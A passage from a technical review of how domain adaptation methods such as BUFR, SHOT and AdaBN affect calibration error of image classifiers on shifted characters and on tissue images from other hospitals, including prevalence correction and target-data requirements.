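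Overconfidence also appears on MNIST-M, which places the digits on patches of colour photographs. Pseudo-labelling left accuracy almost unchanged, at 43.1% compared with 42.7% without adaptation, but ECE rose from 27.0% to 56.1%. Pseudo-labelling can therefore cause overconfidence even with only ten classes if the shift is hard. BUFR reached an accuracy of 96.2% and an ECE of 2.9%, and SHOT did almost as well.

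### Similar accuracy, three times the calibration error

On characters, differences in calibration appear even under shot noise, the mildest shift. The table compares results under shot noise with the average over all 13 shifts. The last column is the sum of average accuracy and ECE, an upper bound on mean confidence. "Matched statistics" means training the network until the mean and variance of each feature match their source values.

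| Method | Accuracy, shot noise | ECE, shot noise | Accuracy, all 13 | ECE, all 13 | Sum, all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 78.5% | 4.8% | 29.5% | 30.8% | 60.3% |
| AdaBN | 84.9% | 4.9% | 46.2% | 30.3% | 76.5% |
| Matched statistics | 85.8% | 4.5% | 51.8% | 26.7% | 78.5% |
| Matched statistics and SHOT-IM | 86.5% | 13.0% | 63.7% | 35.6% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 83.5% | 16.4% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 99.9% |
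| SHOT-IM | 86.3% | 13.7% | 70.3% | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| SHOT | 86.1% | 14.8% | 80.0% | 19.7% | 99.7% |
| Feature Restoration | 86.4% | 4.6% | 74.4% | 12.9% | 87.3% |
| BUFR | 87.0% | 4.2% | 86.1% | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| Fine-tuning on target labels | 87.3% | 8.4% | 86.8% | 7.3% | 94.1% |

On shot noise, SHOT-IM raised accuracy by 7.8 points but nearly tripled ECE. It made 137 mistakes per 1,000 characters, almost all with nearly full confidence. The unadapted network made 215, but its mean confidence was at most 83.3%, so a reviewer who checks doubtful predictions is more likely to find its mistakes. BUFR made 130 mistakes and had a slightly lower ECE than the unadapted network.

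The two rows with matched statistics differ only in whether training includes the confidence-raising loss, so comparing them isolates its effect. On shot noise, adding the loss raised accuracy by 0.7 points and ECE by 8.5. Over all 13 shifts, it raised accuracy by 11.9 points and ECE by 8.9. The loss therefore improved classification on the harder shifts, but worsened calibration about as much as it did on shot noise.

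For pseudo-labels on shot noise, Eastwood and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.5% in one place and 85.0% in another. The lower figure fits the ECE of 16.4% better, because at 85.0% accuracy overconfidence could account for at most 15.0 points of it.

### Why target labels do not guarantee calibration

Fine-tuning on labelled target images gave the highest accuracy on shot noise, but its ECE was twice BUFR's. This may be because the usual training loss compares predicted probabilities with true labels only on the training images.

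Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, trained a network on 10,000 images to distinguish cars from trucks. Early in training, ECE was below 5% on both training and test images, although the network still misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later, it fitted the training images almost perfectly and gave nearly every prediction a confidence close to 100%. ECE then fell towards zero on the training images but rose towards the error rate on the test images. When the network was instead trained on new images in every pass, its test ECE stayed at about 5% or less.

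In these and similar experiments, they found that

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|.

This pattern has been observed but not proved. If fine-tuning had fitted its training characters perfectly, the pattern would allow an ECE of up to 12.7% on shot noise, the network's error rate on that corruption. The measured ECE is 8.4%, two thirds of that.

Fine-tuning also used far fewer labels than source training. Eastwood and colleagues used 80% of the target images for training, or about 320 per class, compared with 2,400 in the source training set. BUFR changes mainly the early layers, so it preserves more of what the network learned from the larger set. This may explain why BUFR was better calibrated even though it used no target labels for training.

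Some of the target labels could instead be used to calibrate the network. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the classification loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after ideal recalibration. They found that the two usually reach their minimums at different points in training. They therefore recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then fitting the final temperature on held-out labelled images. On EMNIST-DA, this could be done with the 10% of target images used for validation (about 1,880). The ECE of 8.4% comes from only one way of using the labels, so another might lower it.

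### Which methods are almost always certain?

Over all 13 shifts, accuracy and ECE add up to more than 99% for pseudo-labelling, SHOT, SHOT-IM and the combination of SHOT-IM with matched statistics. A network that is nearly certain of every prediction produces such a sum whatever its accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues' plots of how often each confidence value occurred also show extreme overconfidence for SHOT-IM. BUFR's sum is 90.8%, close to the 91.7% of the source network on clean characters.

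*MIRA* (2026) measures mean confidence directly and reports it alongside ECE to distinguish better calibration from a mere increase in confidence.

SHOT-IM raised ECE on seven of the 13 shifts, even though it raised accuracy on all of them. Its average ECE of 29.6% was still slightly below the unadapted network's 30.8%, because ECE fell by a large amount on shifts such as inverted pixels and stripes.

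AdaBN's average hides an even clearer split between the five background shifts and the other eight. On the background shifts, ECE averaged 46.5% with AdaBN and 33.9% without adaptation. On the other eight, AdaBN reduced ECE from 28.9% to 20.3%. The most extreme case was grass, where AdaBN raised accuracy only from 2.3% to 6.1% while ECE rose from 21.6% to 61.3%. The unadapted network had low confidence on these unfamiliar images, and the new normalisation statistics made it confident again even though most of its predictions were still wrong.

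Inverted pixels show why new statistics can fail on a shift that looks simple. Inversion changes each pixel value x to 1 − x, so the response of a filter with weights w becomes

Σ w(1 − x) = Σ w − Σ wx.

Apart from the constant Σ w, the response has changed sign. Subtracting the new mean removes the constant, but dividing by a standard deviation cannot restore the sign. Every channel in the first layer is therefore inverted, and AdaBN's accuracy was only 8.1%. BUFR, which can change the filters, reached 88.3% accuracy with an ECE of 3.3%.

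### The severe shift and the spread between runs

Eastwood and colleagues call the sky background the severe shift because AdaBN had its lowest accuracy there. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs that differed only in random seed.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 3.8 ± 0.4% | 42.6 ± 3.5% |
| AdaBN | 3.7 ± 0.7% | 52.4 ± 4.9% |
| Pseudo-labels | 2.7 ± 0.4% | 97.2 ± 0.4% |
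| SHOT-IM | 24.0 ± 7.5% | 76.0 ± 7.5% |
| SHOT | 55.1 ± 23.5% | 42.7 ± 23.0% |
| Feature Restoration | 15.3 ± 6.8% | 58.0 ± 6.8% |
| BUFR | 84.6 ± 0.2% | 5.6 ± 0.3% |

SHOT has almost the same ECE as the unadapted network, but it classifies more than half of the characters correctly instead of one in 26. Its runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so its average does not describe a typical run. The spread was wider on the grass background, where SHOT-IM's accuracy was 42.4 ± 40.9%, which means some runs must have nearly solved the task while others almost completely failed.

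Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how well the network's features separate the classes before adaptation. Without target labels, it is hard to tell a good run from a bad one, because confidence is close to 100% in both. Repeating the adaptation with several seeds and comparing the predictions would help, since failed runs are unlikely to agree with successful ones.

Aligning features does not guarantee stability either. Feature Restoration, which uses the same loss as BUFR, classified only 15.3% of the sky images correctly. Most of BUFR's advantage on this shift must therefore come from training the early layers first.

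### How far the results apply to real images

These datasets are useful for finding faults in methods. Each altered character has a clean original with the same label, and the classes are equally common before and after the shift, so changes in labelling standards or class frequencies cannot explain a failure. If a method becomes overconfident under these conditions, there is little reason to trust its confidence under a more complicated shift.

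Success on these datasets is weaker evidence that a method will work in a new hospital. BUFR and EMNIST-DA come from the same paper, which uses shifts that restoring the original features should solve and tunes each method with target labels. Every image in a target set also undergoes the same kind of change, whereas a hospital's scanner, stain and patients may all change at once. BUFR's ECE of 4.7% is therefore closer to a best case than to the error to expect in a new hospital.

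No other team appears to have repeated the EMNIST-DA calibration tests. Later work on digits mostly asks different questions:

- *SIDDA* (2025) aligned source and target features during training, with access to both sets of images. It improved accuracy and calibration together on the target, including on a version of MNIST-M where ECE fell by about half for one network. On some simple datasets, however, calibration on the source got worse.
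- *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) added shot noise to MNIST at five strengths, because the released MNIST-C images have only one strength per corruption. It measured how often a set of candidate labels contained the true one, rather than ECE.
- Dong and colleagues measured class-wise calibration error when moving between collections of digits. With MNIST as the target, their method reduced it from 5.4% to 1.7% for a small network. Eastwood and colleagues tested only the confidence of the predicted class.

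*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between performance on artificial and real corruptions for networks that label the parts of street scenes. But the study did not compare calibration, and methods with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. On shot noise, SHOT-IM and Feature Restoration differed by at most 0.1 points in accuracy but by 9.1 points in ECE.

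## What happens to calibration error on medical images from other hospitals?

On tissue images from new hospitals, adaptation lowers ECE a great deal, but mainly by reducing the number of mistakes. The most direct evidence comes from Camelyon17. Researchers mostly use the version in WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes this version as 455,954 patches of lymph-node tissue from 50 slides at five hospitals. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels and is labelled "tumour" if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour tissue.

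Eastwood and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on patches from one hospital, where its accuracy was 99.3%. At the other four hospitals, its average accuracy was 55.8%, little better than chance, and its ECE was 40.8%. They then adapted the network to each of these hospitals separately, using 5, 50, 500 or more than 15,000 unlabelled patches per class.

### Calibration error by amount of target data

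The tables give averages over the four target hospitals, with standard deviations over five runs. The column headings give the number of unlabelled patches per class.

| Accuracy | 5 | 50 | 500 | Over 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.8 ± 1.6% | 55.8 ± 1.6% | 55.8 ± 1.6% | 55.8 ± 1.6% |
| AdaBN | 82.6 ± 2.2% | 83.7 ± 1.0% | 83.9 ± 0.8% | 84.0 ± 0.5% |
| Pseudo-labels | 82.5 ± 2.0% | 83.6 ± 1.2% | 85.0 ± 0.8% | 90.6 ± 0.9% |
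| SHOT-IM | 82.6 ± 2.2% | 83.7 ± 1.2% | 86.4 ± 0.7% | 89.9 ± 0.2% |
| Feature Restoration | 84.6 ± 0.6% | 86.0 ± 1.1% | 89.0 ± 0.6% | 89.5 ± 0.4% |
| BUFR | 84.5 ± 0.8% | 87.0 ± 1.2% | 89.1 ± 0.8% | 89.7 ± 0.5% |

| ECE | 5 | 50 | 500 | Over 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 40.8 ± 2.1% | 40.8 ± 2.1% | 40.8 ± 2.1% | 40.8 ± 2.1% |
| AdaBN | 14.7 ± 2.1% | 13.7 ± 0.8% | 13.5 ± 0.7% | 13.5 ± 0.5% |
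| Pseudo-labels | 14.2 ± 1.1% | 13.8 ± 1.0% | 13.0 ± 0.8% | 8.8 ± 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 13.8 ± 1.8% | 13.8 ± 1.1% | 11.9 ± 0.7% | 9.7 ± 0.2% |
| Feature Restoration | 12.9 ± 0.5% | 12.1 ± 1.1% | 9.7 ± 0.6% | 9.8 ± 0.5% |
| BUFR | 12.8 ± 0.8% | 11.1 ± 1.1% | 9.7 ± 0.8% | 9.6 ± 0.6% |

Most of the improvement came from new normalisation statistics. AdaBN cut ECE by 26 points with only ten patches from each hospital. The best result with more than 15,000 patches per class reduced ECE by only 6 points more.

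With 50 patches per class, pseudo-labels and SHOT-IM did no better than AdaBN. The two feature-restoring methods did best with 50 and with 500 patches per class. On the full set, all four trained methods were within 1 point of each other in ECE, about the size of the variation between runs.

Pseudo-labels and SHOT-IM did much better on Camelyon17 than on characters or CIFAR-100-C. Eastwood and colleagues call it an ideal case for such methods because it has only two classes, a large target set, and mostly correct pseudo-labels once the statistics are updated. Both methods reached about 90% accuracy, so even if the networks were certain of every prediction, their ECE would be about 10%, below AdaBN's final 13.5%.

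These comparisons are fair only if Eastwood and colleagues used the same evaluation images for every adaptation set size, because small samples inflate ECE. They do not say whether they did, but the unadapted network's results, including the standard deviations, are identical in every column, which suggests a fixed evaluation set. They also cannot have evaluated the smallest setting, ten patches per hospital, on the patches used for adaptation. With four hospitals and five runs, that would give 200 predictions, so the average accuracy would be a multiple of 0.5 points, but it is 82.6%.

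### Fewer mistakes, but more confident ones

For the smallest and largest adaptation sets, the table gives the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the upper limit on mean confidence. It also gives ECE as a share of the error rate.

| Method | Accuracy + ECE, 5 per class | Accuracy + ECE, over 15,000 | ECE / error rate, 5 per class | ECE / error rate, over 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | 97.3% | 97.5% | 84% | 84% |
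| Pseudo-labels | 96.7% | 99.4% | 81% | 94% |
| SHOT-IM | 96.4% | 99.6% | 79% | 96% |
| Feature Restoration | 97.5% | 99.3% | 84% | 93% |
| BUFR | 97.3% | 99.3% | 83% | 93% |

For every method except AdaBN, more target data brought the sum of accuracy and ECE close to 100%. BUFR's accuracy rose by 5.2 points, but its ECE fell by only 3.2 points, to 9.6%, because its confidence apparently rose by 2.0 points. If confidence had stayed at 97.3%, ECE would have fallen to 7.6%.

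Suppose a hospital uses BUFR's confidence to predict the number of mistakes in 1,000 patches. If the network is overconfident in every bin, the hospital would expect 27 mistakes after the smallest adaptation and get 155. After the largest, it would expect 7 and get 103. The network makes fewer mistakes after the largest adaptation, but the hospital underestimates them by a factor of about 15 instead of 6.

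Judging by the last two columns, BUFR was probably more confident in its remaining mistakes after the largest adaptation than in its mistakes after the smallest. After the smallest adaptation, its mean confidence was 97.3% and it got 15.5% of patches wrong. Even if it was 100% confident in every correct prediction, its average confidence in the wrong ones must have been at least 83%. The same calculation gives at least 93% after the largest adaptation.

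For SHOT-IM on the full set, the minimum is 96%. At least about half of its mistakes must then have a confidence of 90% or higher, so a hospital that reviewed only patches below 90% would miss them.

### Adaptation on a stream of tissue images

*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, found much smaller effects. It tested 16 test-time methods and an unadapted baseline. It mainly examined whether adaptation changes the heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but it also measured ECE.

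They trained five networks on PatchCamelyon, a related set of lymph-node patches, and adapted them to a stream of 15,000 patches from each Camelyon17 hospital. They also tested colorectal tissue in nine classes. Within each hospital, they scored all methods on the same images. The table shows changes averaged over both datasets and all five networks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it measures ranking, not calibration.

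| Method | Change in AUC | Change in ECE, points |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.0 |
| COME | +0.001 | 0.0 |
| SICL | 0.000 | −0.1 |
| New batch statistics | −0.016 | +1.0 |
| LAME | 0.000 | +2.7 |
| T3A | −0.134 | +19.9 |

AdaBN slightly worsened both measures, although it had helped a lot in the earlier test. It can only affect the two convolutional networks, which account for 48% of the runs, so ECE on those networks must have risen by about 2 points. The old batch statistics presumably still suited these networks fairly well. This agrees with the results on corrupted photographs, where AdaBN worsened calibration mainly when the unadapted network was still fairly well calibrated.

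Tent had almost no effect on average. Bahumanya and colleagues used default settings and one gradient step per batch, which is closer to what a hospital without labels could do than the long, tuned training that Eastwood and colleagues used.

T3A and LAME leave the network's features unchanged and adjust only the predictions. T3A updates the last layer's template for each class using the features of confident target images, and LAME makes predictions more alike for images with similar features. Bahumanya and colleagues counted 54 runs in which AUC changed by less than 0.02 but ECE rose by more than 5 points. LAME accounted for 31 of these and T3A for 20. A hospital that monitored only AUC would miss these rises in ECE.

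Across all runs, changes in ECE mostly tracked changes in AUC. In their statistical model, a gain of 0.10 in AUC was associated with a fall of about 9.5 points in ECE. Eastwood and colleagues also found in their test that calibration improved mainly when classification did.

### Preparing a model before it reaches the new hospital

Developers can also try to make calibration more robust to shift without any target images. In a 2025 study, Roschewitz and colleagues compared ways of doing this on eight tasks, four of them medical.

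| Medical task | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue | Camelyon17 hospitals 1 to 3 | Hospitals 4 and 5 |
| Disease on chest X-rays | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
| Grade of diabetic eye disease | EyePACS | Messidor and Aptos |
| Breast density on mammograms | One scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first |

They trained six network designs from scratch. They also fine-tuned four foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of images), and a fifth on the medical tasks only. They used five training losses for each, which produced 420 models in total.

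Fine-tuned foundation models kept their advantage over networks trained from scratch with every recalibration method tested, and recalibration still improved them. For a hospital, the choice between these two types of model may therefore matter as much as recalibration.

The best training loss combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation. Label smoothing here replaces a label of 100% tumour with 97.5%. Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, which encourages higher entropy, whereas Tent minimises it. Without recalibration, the combination gave networks trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks with ordinary photographs, it halved ECE compared with the usual loss. Neither method was as reliable alone. After recalibration, however, the choice of loss made no consistent difference.

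### Why unrelated images help

For a single network, the most effective recalibration method under shift added photographs of textures to the labelled source images. Roschewitz and colleagues gave each photograph a label split equally between the classes. The fit then has to keep confidence high on tissue but low on textures, and a single temperature cannot fully do both.

Suppose a network gives every image, tissue or texture, 95% confidence and is right on 95% of source patches. With one texture for every ten patches, the best confidence is

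(10 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.50) / 11 = 0.91

so the temperature rises to about 1.28. At a second hospital where accuracy is 80%, ECE falls from 15 points to 11. At the first hospital it rises from 0 to 4.

In the experiments, textures also often raised ECE on the source data, including tissue, chest X-ray and retina images. A set of textures about 10% as large as the source calibration set was usually a good compromise. When all the recalibration methods had access to textures, their results did not differ significantly, so plain temperature scaling did as well as a newer method designed for shift.

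This correction cannot adjust to the size of the shift, because it uses no information from the target. The network that Eastwood and colleagues trained was right on 99.3% of source patches but only 56% of target patches. Under the same simplifying assumptions, adding textures would lower its confidence only to about 95%. Robust recalibration is therefore an alternative to adaptation when the shift is moderate, but it would not make a network useful after a shift as large as this one.

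Roschewitz and colleagues also tested ensembles that averaged three models. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked best under shift, although applying it to the average often worked best on source images. A likely reason is that averaging makes predictions less confident, and a temperature fitted on source images after averaging partly reverses this.

On shifted tissue, retina and mammography images, ensembles often did better without textures, presumably because their confidence was already low enough. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member, gave the best results overall.

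### Foundation models across 20 pairs of hospitals

Some developers keep a foundation model frozen and train only a simple classifier on its features. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) tested eight foundation models this way. On Camelyon17, the study trained the classifier on between 140 and 14,000 labelled patches from each hospital in turn and tested it on each of the other four, which gave 20 pairs.

More source labels generally improved calibration at the other hospitals. But when the source and target tasks also defined their classes differently, more labels could make it much worse. In classifiers trained on colorectal tissue and tested on lymph nodes, adding labels raised ECE from about 23% to between 44% and 49% for four of the larger models. Koyun links the difference to how well the classifier transfers. When its AUC on the target was below about 0.85, more source labels worsened target ECE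 in 86% to 88% of cases, compared with 1% to 8% above that value. This is an association in one set of experiments, and a hospital needs target labels to measure the AUC.

These classifiers were usually underconfident on their own test images, so a method that lowers confidence would have worsened the calibration of most of them. When Koyun varied how strongly training penalised large weights in the classifier, the ranking of foundation models by ECE changed almost completely, while their ranking by AUC stayed fairly stable. It would therefore be wrong to call one foundation model better calibrated than another without saying how the classifier was trained.

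Choosing a recalibration method by its results on source data is also unreliable. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods for each of eight models that combine images and text. On retina images, for most of the models, the ranking on source data had little or negative correlation with the ranking on shifted data.

### Aligning scores between scanners

A hospital can also use a small number of unlabelled images to correct a frozen network's scores. Roschewitz and colleagues (2023) replaced each score at a new site with the score of the same rank at the original site, which keeps the images in the same order. If 90% of images from the new site score below 0.3, and 90% from the original site score below 0.5, a score of 0.3 at the new site becomes 0.5.

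They applied this alignment to a network for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, with a decision threshold set for one manufacturer's scanner. On a different scanner in Hungary, it raised the average of sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) and specificity (the share of healthy images cleared) from 65% to 83%. On two other scanners in the United Kingdom, it barely changed this average but restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. 250 unlabelled examinations, or 1,000 images, were enough for stable results.

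Like BUFR, this method restores the original level of confidence, which is correct only if the network is as accurate on the new scanner as on the old one.

Matching scores also requires disease to be about equally common at both sites, as matching features does. This was roughly true in the study, where between 1.8% and 2.5% of mammograms were positive in each dataset and half of the tissue patches contained tumour. If half of the patches at the first hospital contained tumour but only 10% did at the second, alignment would still put half of the second hospital's patches above the threshold. Even if the network ranked every patch perfectly, 40 of every 100 patches there would be false alarms.

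### When the disease is rarer at the new hospital

Adaptation is easier on Camelyon17 than it would often be in practice, because the dataset's classes are balanced. Eastwood and colleagues recommend their method when hospitals differ in imaging and staining but have similar cancer rates. SHOT-IM depends even more on balance, because its diversity term rewards predicting all classes equally often. If only 5% of patches were tumour and SHOT-IM labelled half of them "tumour", at least 45% of its predictions would be wrong, nearly all with very high confidence.

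The small adaptation sets were also balanced, although selecting five patches of each class requires knowing their labels. If 5% of patches are tumour, ten randomly chosen patches contain no tumour 60% of the time. The results with five patches per class are therefore probably too optimistic for a hospital that uses its first ten patches.

ECE can miss the effect of prevalence entirely. Suppose a network gives every prediction 90% confidence and correctly classifies 90% of tumour patches and 90% of healthy ones. It is calibrated when the classes are balanced. The table shows the results for 1,000 patches when only 5% are tumour.

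| Prediction | Patches | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 140 | 45 | 32% | 90% |
| Healthy | 860 | 855 | 99% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

Top-label ECE is still zero, because all predictions fall into the same bin and 90% of them are correct. But a pathologist who trusts a "tumour" prediction will be wrong about two times in three. Comparing the tumour probability with how often tumour occurs gives an error of 16 points. Koyun uses this second measure for two-class tasks. He also kept the classes balanced, because if he had divided the Camelyon17 patches by slide, the share of tumour patches would have ranged from 0.1% to 83%, making the ECE values hard to compare.

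A single temperature cannot correct errors in both directions. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore adds a constant for each class after dividing the logits by a temperature:

new logits = z / t + b

With two classes and a network that was calibrated on the source, t is 1 and b changes the gap between the tumour and healthy logits by

log(π_t / (1 − π_t)) − log(π_s / (1 − π_s))

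where π_s and π_t are the shares of tumour patches at the source and the target. Going from 50% to 5% lowers the gap by 2.94. A tumour probability of 90% becomes 32%, and one of 10% becomes 0.6%, which matches the table. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the predicted class.

The correction needs no labelled target images, but it needs an estimate of how common the disease is at the new hospital. This can come from medical records, epidemiological studies or the network's predictions on unlabelled images. A wrong estimate makes the corrected confidence wrong too. If the hospital assumed a prevalence of 10% instead of 5%, for example, the tumour probability would be 50% instead of 32%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns the detection of early cancer in the oesophagus, points out that the decision rule and the evaluation also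 need the new prevalence.

The formula also assumes that tumour and healthy tissue each look the same at both hospitals. A new stain breaks this assumption, and so does a disease that takes a different physical form in the new population, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. They see no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease differs. For this reason, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* still requires validation on data from the new site after the correction.

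## How much unlabelled target data does calibration need?

The number of unlabelled target images needed depends on what a method estimates from them. About 100 are usually enough to recompute normalisation statistics, and a few hundred to measure average confidence. Retraining a network's features can take thousands, and a guarantee for 15 confidence bins can take tens of thousands. Without a further assumption, no number of unlabelled images is enough to determine how often the network is wrong.

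### Normalisation statistics

AdaBN estimates one mean and one variance per channel. From n independent values, the estimated mean is typically off by 1/√n standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation by about 1/√(2n) of its true value. Halving either error takes four times as many values.

A wrong standard deviation acts like a wrong temperature. In the simple case where the normalisation layer comes directly before the last layer and every channel errs in the same direction, estimating the standard deviation from eight values gives a typical error of 25%. The confidence of a patch that should get 95% could then be anywhere from 91% to 98%. With 100 values, the error is 7% and the range shrinks to between 94% and 96%. For a given number of images, the error is smaller in convolutional layers because they average over every position in each image. But neighbouring positions have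 similar values, so they count for less than the same number of independent values.

Experiments support this estimate. Nado and colleagues varied the batch size on the strongest corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and found that the Brier score improved only marginally beyond 100 images. They saw a similar trend on ImageNet-C. They also reused the statistics of a single batch of 500 images for a whole corruption, with little loss. Having some images with the right kind of shift therefore matters more than having many of them. On Camelyon17, AdaBN achieved most of its gain with only ten patches from each hospital.

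The images must also be representative. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling them, so that the statistics reflect the usual mix of classes. A hospital that took its first 100 patches from one slide would estimate the statistics of that slide, which may be mostly tumour or mostly healthy. Small batches are less of a problem, because the hospital can keep a running average of the statistics. Schneider and colleagues found that a running average closely matched adaptation on the full set, even with one image at a time.

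If there is no systematic shift to correct, re-estimating the statistics only adds sampling error. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, small batches made the network perform worse, and large batches only matched its original performance.

### Keeping some of the source statistics

With few target images, the hospital can take a weighted average of the new statistics and the stored ones, giving the stored ones a weight of N/(N + n), where n is the number of target images and N is a constant the hospital chooses. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 target images.

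Their error analysis shows what the blend trades off. Let d be the distance between the source and target means, in target standard deviations. The expected squared error of the blended mean, in units of the target variance, is

(N² d² + n) / (N + n)²

The term N² d² comes from the outdated source mean, and the term n comes from sampling error. If the mean has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation and the hospital has eight independent values, the error is 0.125 with target statistics alone and 0.063 with source statistics alone. Blending with N = 16 lowers it to 0.042. With 100 values, the same blend lowers the error only from 0.0100 to 0.0086.

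Blending can also increase the error. If the mean has moved by one standard deviation, using N = 16 with eight target values gives an error of 0.46, almost four times the error from target statistics alone. The formula gives the smallest error at N = 1/d², so a larger shift calls for a smaller N.

The table shows results for a 50-layer network on ImageNet-C. It gives the mean corruption error, which was 76.7% without adaptation.

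| Target images | N = 1 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8% | 72.7% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| 128 | 62.8% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| 512 | 62.4% | 62.2% | 61.9% |

Giving a single target image half the weight (N = 1) is much worse than not adapting, but giving it a weight of 3% (N = 32) is better than not adapting. With 128 or more images, the choice of N changes the error by little more than 1 point. The best N in these experiments rose with the number of images, which the formula for the mean does not predict, so the formula explains the trade-off but cannot be used to set N precisely. These results also measure the error rate rather than ECE, and new statistics can lower the error rate while raising ECE, as AdaBN did for six corruptions of CIFAR-100-C.

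### Retraining the features

Methods that change a network's weights must estimate far more. Eastwood and colleagues measured accuracy on EMNIST-DA, their set of altered characters, using 5 to 400 unlabelled images per class. "Matched covariances" extends the earlier "matched statistics" by also matching how the features vary together.

| Method | 5 per class | 20 per class | 50 per class | 400 per class |
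|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched statistics | 49.3% | 50.4% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| Matched covariances | 55.4% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 45.8% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| SHOT-IM | 48.3% | 51.2% | 54.7% | 73.4% |
| Feature Restoration | 50.8% | 60.1% | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| BUFR | 78.0% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 86.2% |

With 47 classes, five images per class already make 235 images. Matching means and variances gained almost nothing from more data, which is consistent with the finding that about 100 images are enough to estimate such statistics. Matching covariances gained 13 points from more data. This method must estimate 8,256 variances and covariances for the 128 features in the network's last hidden layer, rather than just 128 variances.

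SHOT-IM gained 25 points, most of them between 50 and 400 images per class. BUFR was more accurate with five images per class than any other method was with 400. BUFR changes the later layers little, so it has less to learn from the target images.

Eastwood and colleagues did not report ECE for the smaller sets, so the figures here are inferred. On the full set, nearly all of SHOT-IM's predictions had confidence close to 100%, so its ECE was about equal to its error rate. If its confidence was just as high with less data, its ECE was about 52% with five images per class and 27% with 400. BUFR's mean confidence on the full set was at most 90.8%. Its accuracy with five images per class was 78.0%, so if its mean confidence was still about 90.8%, its ECE was at least about 13%, compared with 4.7% on the full set.

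Both inferences assume that confidence does not depend on the size of the set. But on Camelyon17, the upper limit on BUFR's mean confidence rose by 2 points between the smallest and largest sets. If confidence also rose on characters, ECE with little data was lower than these figures suggest.

### More images or more updates?

A larger set usually also means more training updates. Eastwood and colleagues used batches of 256 images and 150 passes through the data for most methods. If they kept these settings for the small sets, 235 characters fit into one batch and give 150 updates, whereas 18,800 characters give about 11,100. In that case, some of SHOT-IM's gain may come from the extra updates rather than the extra data.

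More distinct images and more updates can affect ECE in opposite ways. More distinct images make the network less likely to adapt to peculiarities of a small sample. More updates give entropy minimisation more time to raise confidence, and Tent's calibration error rose along a stream with a single type of corruption. The extra updates may help explain why the confidence-raising methods approached 100% confidence on the full Camelyon17 set.

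An experimenter could separate the effects of the number of updates and the number of distinct images by varying each while holding the other fixed. A hospital can likewise collect many images but limit the number of updates.

More unlabelled images cannot correct a flaw in the entropy objective. A larger set gives a less noisy estimate of the average entropy over all target images, but even the exact average is lowest for a network that is certain of everything. Labelled training is different, as the experiments of Carrell and colleagues showed, because new labels, unlike new unlabelled images, keep exposing confident mistakes.

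### Estimating the target accuracy

Recalibrating a frozen network with a single temperature requires less data than retraining it, because the method estimates only a few averages. Penso and Goldberger's UTDC method matches confidence to an estimate of target accuracy. The threshold technique computes this estimate as a share of the target images. If the true share is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 images, 2 with 400 and 0.4 with 10,000.

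Beyond a few hundred images, other sources of error matter more than the number of images. The feature-distance technique that Penso and Goldberger prefer was off by 3 to 5 points on average. Schneider and colleagues tried a similar prediction on ImageNet-C. For each family of corruptions, such as noise or blur, they fitted a line between feature distance and error rate on one corruption and applied it to the others in that family. For adapted networks, the predictions were off by 4 to 8 points on average, even though each distance was measured on 50,000 images.

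Small target sets can also bias these accuracy predictions. The distance used in UTDC includes the squared difference between the average source and target features. With 500 independent features of variance 1, sampling error adds about 5 to this squared difference for 100 target images, even without any shift, but only 0.05 for 10,000. A hospital with few images would therefore overestimate the shift and underestimate the model's accuracy. UTDC learns how accuracy relates to distance from altered copies of the source set, so the hospital could reduce this bias by making each copy the same size as the target set.

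Penso and Goldberger test a third technique, which trains a second network on pseudo-labels and predicts the error from how much its parameters differ from the original's. This technique requires enough target images to train a network.

PseudoCal blends pairs of target images and fits a temperature to the blends. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) report in *PseudoCal* that the method still helped when the adapted network was only about 30% accurate. A set of 100 images can produce thousands of blends, but these provide little more information than the images themselves. If 80% of blends keep their label on average, the share in a set built from 100 images could easily be 4 percentage points too high or too low.

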